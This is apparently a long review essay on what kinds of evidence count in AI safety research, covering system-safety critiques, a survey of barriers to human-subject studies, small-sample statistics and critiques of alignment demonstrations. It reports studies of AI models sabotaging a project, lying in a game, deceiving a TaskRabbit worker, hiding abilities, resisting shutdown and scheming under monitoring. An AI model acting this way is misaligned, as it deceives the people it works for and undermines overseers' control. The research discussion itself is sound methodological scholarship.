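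*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) introduced Leveson's lessons to people working on AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applied them to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which had defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition confuses safety with reliability. A very accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous in the hands of a government that persecutes people. Airlines can safely use imperfect weather forecasts because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that an AI model cannot be safe in isolation.

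Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model for allocating extra medical care that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. In the United States, less money goes to Black patients than to others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were concerned about bias and looked for it, but did not see that spending was a biased measure.

The system-safety argument is convincing but incomplete. The model still matters, and Kroll and colleagues accept that good model-level properties are necessary. In the scenario with Maya, 10 of the 12 models never sabotaged the project, so switching to one of them would probably have protected it without any change in supervision.

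Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future systems, although system safety does not require this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses Leveson's approach to trace how people might lose control of AI, with an intelligence agency's chat-monitoring agents as its example. The framework covers a simple control system. It does not address alignment, groups of agents or self-modifying systems, and the paper leaves open whether it could work for superhuman AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the same method to the filters, monitors, identity checks and incident procedures around an advanced model. These safeguards may interact in ways that testing each one separately would not reveal.

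Alignment research and system safety are both concerned with worst cases. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* notes that STAMP concerns control under worst-case conditions, and Navaie cites Leveson in support of his own standards. The fields differ in that alignment researchers consider a component that might deliberately work around its controls. Kroll and colleagues advise analysts to assume that the people in a system are generally acting in good faith, but alignment researchers can't assume the same of the model.

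### Values, forecasts and method

The disagreement over anticipated and documented harms is largely about forecasts. Bristow and colleagues suggest that one root difference between the alignment and ethics communities is how likely they think uncontrollable AI agents are. People in the alignment community generally expect such agents to become possible eventually, while those in the ethics community tend to see the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. Both groups are internally divided, but this difference explains much of the disagreement. If a catastrophe is close to impossible, it makes little sense to divert effort from harms that are already happening. Field studies of today's systems cannot settle how likely such a catastrophe is.

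Researchers' forecasts of AI progress also influence which methods they value. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little use for an ethnography that will take three, however good it is. Much of the apparent disdain for fieldwork may be a judgement that its results will arrive too late.

People who agree on the forecasts can still disagree about values. Bristow and colleagues describe alignment research as mainly utilitarian, focused on protecting as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Two people who both think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe could therefore fund very different research. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that a model could pass a regulatory safety standard aimed at mass casualties and still discriminate against people who depend on social services.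 Researchers cannot settle how much each harm matters by gathering more evidence, and a disagreement about priorities is no reason to doubt an interview study's findings.

Whether to study models or settings is mostly a question of method, and researchers could test part of it directly. They could give several models the same work under several kinds of supervision, then compare how much the model and the supervision each affect the rate of undetected sabotage. The results would probably vary between tasks, but they would be more useful than a general argument about whether safety is technical or sociotechnical.

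Claims about worst cases and claims about ordinary practice are often compatible. A model may be capable of sabotage even if most developers have never encountered any. It is a mistake to treat a staged failure as an estimate of how often sabotage occurs, or a year of use with no observed sabotage as proof that it cannot occur.

To make their findings more credible, alignment researchers and field researchers could both adopt one of Navaie's principles, that the more serious the consequences of being wrong, the stronger the evidence should be. For an alignment experiment, that could mean asking another team to rerun the code and try to disprove the result. For a field study, a second group could analyse the same transcripts or repeat the interviews at another company, although confidentiality agreements would sometimes prevent this.

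## Cost, careers and access as barriers to human research

Repeating an interview study at a second company takes months and needs the company's agreement. Many researchers who think such studies are worthwhile never run one. The best evidence on why comes from *Studying People to Study AI*, for which Jessica Bo and five colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. They asked about "human research", meaning any study that collects data directly from people, which includes laboratory experiments and online surveys as well as field studies.

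### Who took part

Bo and colleagues recruited participants mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts technical safety researchers, ethicists and policy specialists. They found others through social media and high-impact papers. As their main research area, 32 participants chose technical work (including alignment), 26 sociotechnical work, 25 governance, and 10 normative work such as philosophy. About 71% were at universities. Only seven worked in industry, although AI companies do a large part of alignment research.

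Researchers sceptical of human research are probably under-represented, especially in the interviews, because people who volunteer to talk about it tend to like it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the real differences between disciplines to be larger than they measured. They also disclose that all six of them have done human research.

### How useful researchers think it is

The participants read four scenarios. Two described present risks, one from coding assistants that erode programmers' skills and the other from biased AI decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. The other two described risks further in the future, the loss of smaller languages and human extinction caused by misaligned AI. Participants rated biased decisions and extinction as the more severe risks. For each scenario, they also rated the usefulness of four research methods on a five-point scale. Some methods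 involved people, such as testing employees' programming skills over time, and others did not, such as running a benchmark.

Bo and colleagues calculated how much more useful each participant rated the human methods than the non-human ones. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for the fact that each person gave several answers and may lean one way throughout. Its estimates work like this:

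1. The baseline is a sociotechnical researcher judging a severe, present risk. This person rates human methods 0.74 points higher than non-human ones.
2. If the researcher is technical, subtract 0.32.
3. If the risk lies in the future, subtract 0.33.
4. If the risk is low, subtract 0.38.

The preference for human methods is 0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09, or almost zero, when a technical researcher judges a severe future risk. It is 0.42 when the same researcher judges a severe present risk, and 0.41 when a sociotechnical researcher judges a severe future risk. Moving the risk into the future therefore weakens the preference about as much as asking a technical researcher instead of a sociotechnical one.

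The sum assumes that the effects add, meaning that technical researchers rate human methods lower by the same amount for every risk. Extinction was also the only severe future risk, and it had its own list of methods. One was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI systems about worrying behaviour. Someone who saw little value in that might still see value in observing how supervisors check an agent's work. Still, the 0.09 figure suggests that the researchers most concerned with loss of control are roughly indifferent to human research, rather than hostile to it.

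Participants also rated how often they did various kinds of human research and how much they would want to. The second rating was higher for every kind of research in every discipline. Bo and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what researchers value and what they do. The size of the gap means little, because one scale ran from "never" to "always" and the other from "definitely not" to "definitely", and because saying one would like to do more takes no effort.

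Participants showed no clear preference between qualitative and quantitative studies, between experiments and observation, or between representative and specialised samples, but they wanted to do field studies more than laboratory studies. Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers care about ecological validity, which is whether a result holds in ordinary settings. If so, a lack of interest is unlikely to explain the shortage of field studies.

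### Time and money

Respondents rated what had held them back on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged highest, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3, lack of participants at 1.8 and lack of collaborators at 1.7. Doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust averaged only 1.2.

These ratings suggest that disagreements over evidence matter less than budgets, but they may understate the disagreements, because it is easier to tell a surveyor that you are short of time than that you think a colleague's methods are weak. Lack of time also partly reflects priorities. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies and wanted to return to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result and the project is then finished.

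The same interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, which almost certainly excludes salaries. Another had planned a neuroscience-based study of people interacting with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a major grant. These are two individual accounts, and two other interviewees said their laboratories supported human research adequately.

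Costs vary widely with the type of study. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets $11,000 to $15,000 for an online experiment with about 750 crowdworkers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment on social media feeds, reports spending over $400,000 on recruitment alone. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to find enough who were eligible and would keep a browser extension installed.

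Interview studies can be cheap by comparison. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, at one point paid experienced software developers $150 an hour to take part in an experiment. At that rate, the 17 one-hour interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues would have cost about $2,550. The larger expense is the researchers' time. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) used 21 interviews, which produced about 290 pages of transcript to analyse. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that a field study depends on building partnerships and might take ten times as long as other research for a smaller result.

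### Supervisors, ethics boards and funders

Junior researchers depend heavily on their supervisors, and several of those Bo and colleagues interviewed had been discouraged. One student's mentors opposed any work with human subjects. Another student's supervisor cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, so the student was fitting questions about people into a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI work. A third, in a highly theoretical group, avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think she was there only as a woman doing "woman" research.

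In the survey, worries about careers averaged only 0.9 out of 4, the lowest rating of any barrier. This is consistent with the interviews, because an average over students and professors can be low even when some students have a serious problem. Supervision may also affect other ratings. A student whose supervisor steers them towards benchmarks may later avoid interview studies because they never learned to run one. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9, compared with 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers. Bo and colleagues recommend joint supervision across departments and places for human research in AI safety fellowships, which now mostly train people in technical methods.

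Ethics review is another barrier that is harder for newcomers. Universities usually require a board to approve research on people before it starts, and one interviewee said the wait can break a project's momentum. Technical researchers rated their difficulty with ethics compliance at 1.6, while sociotechnical researchers rated theirs at 0.7. Unfamiliarity probably explains much of this difference. Some interviewees in companies and non-profits had the opposite problem of having no formal ethics review to go through. A policy manager at one non-profit gets around this by paying for student fellowships at universities.

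Funders influence research methods through the topics they advertise. Bo and colleagues argue that calls framed in technical terms discourage people from writing proposals. They cite as examples OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in 2025.

This is only partly fair to the Alignment Project. One part of its research agenda, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, calls for studies of people, such as trials of human auditors who investigate suspicious activity by an AI system, and research on how to keep them attentive when nearly everything they see is harmless. This problem is similar to that of the developer who trusts passed tests. However, the agenda describes controlled experiments and does not mention observing people who already supervise AI in their jobs. A field researcher could contribute, but would have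 to make the case for fieldwork unprompted.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications to the fund led to 60 awards, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The announcement describes three projects, which cover a safer design for AI systems, economic theory about incentives, and a more predictable training method. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a large one could have covered the abandoned $300,000 study. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund is closed to applications and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

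Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, has its own research agenda, centred on misaligned models and on overseeing systems with superhuman abilities. The agenda still leaves room for fieldwork because Schmidt Sciences asks for evaluations with predictive validity, and researchers need deployment data to find out whether a test predicts what happens in deployment.

Bo and colleagues warn that if funders and conferences required studies to include people, this would encourage "human-washing", or superficial involvement of human participants that makes research look valid without making it so. A team could satisfy such a rule by adding a quick test on crowdworkers to a benchmark paper, even if the question concerned experienced engineers. Some interviewees thought that existing experiments on people and AI were badly designed or did not answer the questions they posed. The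 warning is a good argument for training and proper budgets, and against counting participants as a measure of quality.

### Permission to observe

A funded researcher still needs access to a workplace. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024) recommends finding a "gatekeeper" in the company who can negotiate with staff beforehand. The researcher and the company then sign agreements on confidentiality and on who owns any intellectual property from the project.

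Gatekeepers can affect who takes part in a study. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, the director of the company's AI programme approached project managers, who passed the invitation on. Twenty-one people volunteered, including the director. Employees who thought the programme was a mistake might have hesitated to join because the invitation came through their managers, or might have spoken less openly if they did.

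Companies that build AI can be harder for researchers to enter than organisations that use it. For *Power and Play* (2024), researchers approached company teams to study how they discuss AI ethics, and many were reluctant because the work was sensitive. The paper notes that public bodies are used to outside scrutiny and that medicine has professional norms and legal duties that AI companies lack. Field studies may therefore tell us more about hospitals and public agencies than about the laboratories where the most capable agents are in use. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to admit a few outside assessors, but this falls far short of general access for field researchers.

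For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and met similar reticence. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite several attempts to reach more. The interviews covered 16 studies, three of which their researchers did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee suggested securing the right to publish by contract, but researchers who depend on a company for access have little bargaining power.

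Records of use could replace some observation, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that private companies own the vast majority of data on how people use AI over long periods in ordinary life. Experience with social media suggests that even a company willing to share data may impose conditions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes data use agreements, long delays and poor-quality data that outsiders cannot check.

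AI companies mostly offer academics use of their models. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten access programmes for researchers, six of them run by AI companies. The programmes provide credits, user accounts or computing time, which help researchers test a model but don't show them how other people use it. University review can delay even this access. Staff at Lavinda's university must request a review before they adopt even free AI tools. In one case there, reported by the applicant, a request to use an award of 25 accounts had received no substantive answer after 18 days.

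Business customers and other organisations can be slow partners too. Interviewees in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) described spending half a year finding out what data a partner had. One interviewee spent a year persuading a partner to share its data, partly by sending students to work there as interns.

Researchers can avoid some of these negotiations by meeting workers outside the workplace. Employees often start using AI on their own initiative and may not want their employer to know. For *Configuration Work* (2025), researchers invited people to a studio where they could bring their conversation logs, show how they used AI and speak openly. However, researchers in a studio can't observe the deadlines and colleagues that influence how carefully people check an AI system's work.

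### Models that change faster than studies

Developers release new models while researchers negotiate access, recruit participants and wait for reviewers. Amy Orben and Nathan Matias, who study digital technology, warn that research on its harms is in a "failing cycle" and moves too slowly to hold companies to account, according to the University of Cambridge.

A model can change during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A three-month experiment could mix results from both versions without anyone realising. If a reviewer then asks about a newer model, the researchers have to recruit new participants, whereas they could simply rerun a benchmark.

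Developers' growing reluctance to work without AI has also made controlled trials harder to run. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which AI tools made experienced developers about 19% slower. It began a follow-up that August with 57 developers, again deciding at random whether they could use AI on each task. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem. It concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated how much AI speeds developers up. METR now plans, among other things, to continue observing how developers use AI. Observation doesn't require anyone to give up the tool, so this reluctance may affect field research less than controlled trials.

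Several audits have measured how old the tested models are when a study appears. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined a deliberately varied set of 40 studies and found that the newest model tested was typically 395 days old in journal articles and 56 days old in preprints. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) searched 11,628 records of medical research. Among studies where the model's age could be calculated, the average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months by mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints.

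Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag in trials to the choice of model rather than to slow research. Overall, trials were further behind than other research because 62% of them tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind, though there were only 22 such trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that researchers could fix much of the problem by choosing newer models.

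This conclusion is too strong, because the data do not show when each trial chose its model. Suppose a team picked GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was still fairly new, and published two years later. The trial would count as a study of a discontinued family, although the real problem was how long the trial took. The result for observational studies is more encouraging for field researchers, because the models in those studies were about as old as the models in most other empirical work.

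In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models tested in thousands of papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on a capability index, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Slow publication should not affect this result because the comparison uses the date of testing, but most papers did not give that date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. *Frontier Lag* does not establish whether delay, lack of access or something else is responsible.

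*Everyone Else Does It* (2025) describes computing researchers who have adapted to the pace by posting preprints while conferences and journals struggle to keep up. Authors interviewed for *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) try to "future-proof" their papers so that reviewers won't dismiss the work when a better model comes out. For instance, they present a system mainly as a way to study users' behaviour.

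This strategy has some merit. Iacono proposes that findings about trust, learning or workflow often go out of date more slowly than claims about what a model can do, although he has not tested the idea. Developers could easily keep treating passed tests as proof after replacing the agents they were using in the summer of 2025. This shortcut might even become more common as agents make fewer visible mistakes. To find out, later researchers would need to know which agents the developers used and how often those agents failed. Field researchers can't prevent software updates in someone else's workplace, but they can record the version in use on each day of observation and return after a major update to see whether people check its work differently.

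## What a small qualitative study can and cannot establish

Interviews with 17 developers can be good evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another. Take the developers who treat passed tests as proof that an agent's code is right. Researchers could make four different claims about this shortcut:

1. It happens. At least some developers use it.
2. It happens in a particular way. For example, developers stop reading the code once they see that the tests have passed.
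3. It happens with a particular frequency, such as in a third of all reviews.
4. It never happens under certain conditions, such as at firms where a second person reviews every change.

One well-documented case can establish the first claim, and a well-chosen case can test the second. The third claim requires a representative sample. The fourth requires very many cases, or a good reason to think the event is impossible.

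### What twelve interviews can detect

Suppose that a share p of a large population of developers uses the shortcut, and a researcher interviews n of them, chosen independently and at random. Each has a 1 − p chance of not using it, so the chance that none of them uses it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one who does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 12 interviews, this gives:

| Share of developers who use the shortcut | Chance that at least one of 12 uses it |
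|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 97% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 11% |

Twelve interviews usually uncover common practices but often miss rare ones. The table's figures also depend on everyone who uses the shortcut mentioning it. If only half do, the chance of hearing about a shortcut that 25% of developers use falls from 97% to 80%.

Estimating a frequency is much harder. If 6 of the 12 use the shortcut, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole population that uses it runs from about 21% to 79%. The sociologist Mario Small calculates in *How many cases do I need?* (2009) that a survey needs 385 respondents to estimate the share who would answer yes to a single yes-or-no question to within five percentage points.

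Even if none of the 12 developers interviewed uses the shortcut, it could still be fairly common. If 22% of all developers used it, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 12 did, so 22% is the 95% upper bound on the share who use it.

When a study finds no occurrences of an event, the upper bound on the event's rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 cases with no occurrences. Interviews cannot cover that many cases, but a large software company may have records of far more code reviews.

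Even 3,000 clean cases would not justify the word "never", because they cover only the conditions in which they occurred. Navaie points out that people can give a capable AI system a practically unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can exclude every failure. A stronger argument for "never" would come from the design of the workplace. If the software blocks the release of any change until a second person approves it, we can conclude without counting cases that one developer can't release code alone.

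### Interviews at one firm

The calculations above assume that interviews are independent, but interviews with colleagues are not, because colleagues share tools, rules and managers, and copy one another's habits.

In an extreme case, a firm's software might entirely determine whether its developers use the shortcut. If a quarter of firms have software that leads all their developers to use it, a researcher who interviews 12 people at one firm has a 25% chance of finding the shortcut, the same as with one interview. If nobody there uses it, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of firms whose developers do is 95%.

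Most practices depend only partly on the firm. The intraclass correlation measures how much members of a group resemble one another, and is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. If the correlation is ρ, n interviews at one firm give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 12 interviews to the equivalent of about six. This affects the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, since 12 of their 17 participants worked for one company.

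It isn't always obvious what to count as a case, either. *Which Cases Do I Need?*, a review of qualitative methods, argues that researchers construct their cases by deciding which social category to study. If 12 developers at one firm each describe five code reviews, a researcher could count 60 reviews, 12 developers or one firm. For a claim about how company rules affect oversight, the study would have only one case, the firm.

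### Choosing cases for a reason

Researchers often try to solve these problems by making a small sample look representative. Small thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a student, Jane, who wants to know what working-class African Americans think about immigration. She telephones 100 people at random. Sixty hang up, 40 agree to talk, and 35 complete a long interview. The 35 may differ from the people who hung up, and they are too few for confident estimates anyway.

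Small suggests that Jane should treat her interviews as a series of cases and choose each one in the light of those before it. A researcher studying the passed-tests shortcut could work in the same way:

1. The first developer explains that she stops reading once the tests pass.
2. The researcher looks for a similar developer, to see whether the same thing happens. Small calls this literal replication.
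3. The researcher then looks for a developer whose tests are known to be poor. If trust in the tests explains the shortcut, this person should read more carefully. This is theoretical replication.
4. The researcher revises the explanation and the questions after each interview, and continues until new interviews add little.

This procedure can produce a claim about conditions, such as "when tests pass, whether developers keep reading depends on how reliable they think the tests are". Small regards this as a much better hypothesis than "all developers trust tests", because the researcher has observed a reason for it. The procedure can't produce a percentage, because the researcher picked the cases deliberately and asked each person different questions.

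He goes too far, however, in suggesting that Jane's findings would deserve as much confidence as a long series of psychology experiments. An experimenter can assign people to conditions at random, whereas developers with poor tests may also differ in experience, workload or the kind of software they write, and any of these could explain why they read more carefully.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies urban planning, makes a bolder case for small studies in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), arguing that researchers can generalise from a single case. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. Likewise, one firm where both reviewers approve code without reading it would disprove the claim that a second reviewer always prevents code from being approved unread.

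Flyvbjerg also argues that a carefully chosen case can support a broader conclusion. In his example, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents were causing brain damage among workers. It chose a workplace that followed all the safety regulations rather than sampling workplaces at random. If workers were suffering damage even there, workers at less careful firms probably were too. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. In AI oversight, a critical case could be a firm with well-trained reviewers, strict rules and plenty of time. If reviewers there still approved agents' code after seeing only the test results, the problem would probably be widespread.

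It is hard to know whether a case is critical. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of power because rational planning was unusually strong there. If power could override planning in Aalborg, he reasoned, it could do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he realised that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also unusually powerful, so the inference no longer held. A study of experienced developers could have the same problem. They might seem the least likely to take shortcuts, but their experience might also make them overconfident.

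Critics of case studies worry that researchers find what they expect. Flyvbjerg replies that close contact with a case tends to correct researchers' assumptions, and he cites several who had to abandon their initial hypotheses. These accounts show that a case study can change a researcher's mind, but not how often it leaves a wrong assumption uncorrected, because a researcher who never noticed the mistake could not report it.

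### When more interviews add nothing new

Qualitative researchers often justify the size of a study by stating that it reached "saturation", the point at which further data add nothing new. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, identify four versions of the idea:

- Interviewees repeat what others have already said.
- The analysis produces no new themes.
- The researcher has enough material to develop the categories of an emerging theory.
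- The researcher has found examples of categories chosen in advance.

A study can reach one of these points long before another. After five interviews, a researcher may have heard every interviewee mention trusting the tests but still not understand when they do and don't trust them.

Saunders and colleagues observe that saturation is a prediction about data that nobody has collected. The prediction is weakest for rare practices. Suppose 5% of developers let one agent approve another agent's work, and this has not come up in 12 interviews. There is an 86% chance that it won't come up in the next three either, so three interviews in a row with nothing new are poor evidence that nothing remains to be found.

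Some researchers measure saturation as a proportion. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes an approach by Guest and colleagues, who divide the number of themes found so far by the number found in the whole study and report when the figure reaches 80% or 90%. This helps researchers judge whether the later interviews were worthwhile. But the total includes only themes that the study found, so the figure always reaches 100%, however many practices the researchers missed.

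How soon a study reaches saturation, the point at which new interviews stop changing its themes, depends partly on how finely researchers divide those themes. A single theme such as "relies on tests" will stop changing sooner than separate themes for developers who write the tests themselves, let the agent write them or never look at them. Saturation is a sensible reason to stop interviewing when the aim is to describe common practices, but it does not show that the sample is representative or that the list of practices is complete.

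### Testing an explanation in one case

A case study can also test explanations of how something happened. One method is process tracing, which Levy's *Case Studies* lists among the main designs for case research. The researcher works out what evidence each explanation implies at each stage between cause and outcome, then looks for that evidence.

Suppose a coding agent introduces a serious fault, a developer approves the change, and the fault reaches customers. One hypothesis is that she stopped reading the code because the tests had passed. The alternative is that she was in a hurry and would have approved the change anyway. Before looking at the evidence, a researcher gives the first hypothesis a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4.

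To apply Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies these prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. The result is the odds given the evidence.

In an interview, the developer says she trusts the tests. The researcher estimates that 90% of developers would say this if the hypothesis were true, but that 75% of hurried developers would say it too. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 75 = 1.2, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.2:4. The remark therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis only from 20% to 23%.

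Now suppose a screen recording shows her reading the change line by line and closing it two seconds after the tests passed, with nothing else in her calendar that afternoon. The researcher estimates a 50% chance of such a recording if the hypothesis is true and 5% if she was simply in a hurry. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%.

The recording is stronger evidence because we would not expect to see it if the alternative explanation were true. A vivid quotation from the interview might be more memorable, but it would not help decide between the explanations if a hurried developer could just as easily have said it. To test explanations, researchers therefore need to ask what each one predicts, and they will often need records as well as interviews.

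The numbers are judgements, and researchers can fool themselves by choosing them after seeing the evidence, so it helps to write them down beforehand. Researchers must also consider other explanations, since an unexpected phone call could also have made the developer close the file. Likelihood ratios multiply only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis. Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 10, would raise the probability to 96%, but five similar remarks by the same person would raise it little more than one remark would.

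The 71% applies to this one failure and is not the share of all missed faults that passed tests explain. Saylor (2018), in *Why Causal Mechanisms and Process Tracing Should Alter Case Selection Guidance*, argues that explaining an individual case is a different task from testing a pattern across cases. Still, one well-supported explanation can justify an experiment. An alignment researcher could hide the test results until reviewers had finished reading and see whether they caught more sabotage.

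### Applying a finding elsewhere

Qualitative researchers use the term "transferability" for the extent to which a finding from one setting applies in another. This depends on whether the settings are alike in the ways that matter to the explanation. Researchers can't check every setting where someone might apply their findings, but they can describe the one they studied in enough detail for readers to make the comparison.

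If a study finds that developers stop reading because an automatic signal reassures them, the finding may also apply to a hospital where a green light marks an AI system's advice as checked. It would be less relevant to a laboratory where agents run overnight and nobody reviews their work. The number of developers interviewed matters little to either comparison.

Health researchers make such judgements formally with GRADE-CERQual, which grades confidence in the findings of reviews that combine qualitative studies, so that people who write health guidelines can see how far to rely on each finding. *Health workers' perceptions and experiences of using mHealth technologies*, a review of mobile technology in primary care, used its four components to grade confidence in each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. *Retention in trials*, a review of people's reasons for dropping out of clinical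 trials, started by assuming high confidence and lowered the grade when the reviewers found problems.

An assessment of the passed-tests finding by Dhanorkar and colleagues might look like this:

| Component | Question | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Are there problems with how the researchers designed or conducted the studies? | Some concern. Developers described their own behaviour, and most worked for the interviewers' employer. |
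| Coherence | Does the finding fit the data clearly and convincingly? | Little concern. The finding is about some developers, so it allows for others who read everything. |
| Adequacy | Are the data rich and plentiful enough? | Serious concern. They come from one study, with about an hour per person. |
| Relevance | Do the data apply to the setting in the question? | It depends on the question. |

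The grade depends heavily on how relevant the interviews are to the question. *Recruiters' perspectives and experiences of trial recruitment processes*, a plan for another health review, distinguishes direct, indirect, partial and uncertain relevance. The interviews are directly relevant to whether experienced developers took this shortcut in 2025, but only indirectly relevant to whether supervisors would miss deliberate sabotage, because the developers talked about ordinary work. A reasonable grade might be moderate for the first question and low for the second.

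GRADE-CERQual is meant for findings drawn from several studies, so applying it to one study is only an illustration. Its grades depend on the assessors' judgement and do not measure frequency, so researchers could have high confidence that a practice exists even if it is rare. Its main advantage is that assessors have to give a reason for each concern. Those reasons would be more useful to alignment researchers than a general verdict on qualitative evidence, which technical researchers tend to value less than their colleagues do.

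### Small demonstrations in alignment research

Alignment researchers also publish results from small numbers of cases. They often call these existence proofs, meaning that they show something can happen, but not how often. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested whether language models would lie in a game designed to make lying the best strategy. It reports between 2 and 30 trials per model and omits error bars because there were too few trials. If a model lied in both of two trials, its true rate of lying in the game could be as low as 22%.

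The most detailed criticism of such work is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at UK AISI. It compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

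Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models' behaviour in exaggerated terms. They add that these criticisms do not apply to every study.

One of their examples is a well-known report that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Accounts of the incident often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. In another example, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. This result fits the worrying idea that models can hide their abilities, but it could also be explained by models following instructions, which is ordinary behavior.

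They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model has conflicting goals, such as completing a task and allowing itself to be shut down. Researchers could give the model a similar conflict in a harmless setting, for instance by telling it to recommend one dessert and then saying that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its behaviour in the shutdown experiment may have little to do with self-preservation.

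A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need good controls, but he argued that other claims need them less. If a model carries out a plan too sophisticated to be an accident, that one demonstration may establish that it has the ability. When red-teamers test the claim that a model always follows its specification, a single violation refutes it.

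This is the same logic as Flyvbjerg's black swan, and it holds as long as the violation is real. A model that gives wrong answers because someone told it to has not violated anything. An existence proof needs few cases, but the measurement must capture what researchers say it captures (construct validity).

Summerfield and colleagues also respond to the argument that anecdotes are enough when the worst case would be catastrophic. They compare a model's misbehaviour to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out, which could be cheating or a mistake. Only a pattern of such calls can distinguish the two. They accept that AI changes quickly and that researchers should sometimes publish preliminary results, but they think the field has favoured speed too much.

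### Is there a double standard?

It would be inconsistent to dismiss 17 interviews as anecdotes while treating a few striking transcripts from a staged scenario as serious evidence. But the two kinds of study do differ, and some of the differences favour model experiments.

The main advantage of model experiments is that researchers can usually rerun them and change one thing at a time, which field researchers can't do with a workplace. *SchemeArena* (2026) systematically varies the conditions to separate a model's tendency to scheme from its ability to do so when given guidance. It also tests whether awareness of monitoring changes a model's behavior. Reruns are not always possible, though. *The Secret Agenda* lost most of its trials of one model, and every trial run through one hosting service, when an account and a platform closed.

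Running one scenario many times, like interviewing many people at one firm, also gives little evidence about other settings. Ten of the models that Lynch and colleagues tested in the scenario with Maya never sabotaged the project in 20 runs each. For any one of these models, the 95% upper bound on the sabotage rate is about 14%. Another 2,000 clean runs would bring that bound close to zero, but only for that scenario. They would reveal little about how the model would behave in a hospital or a bank.

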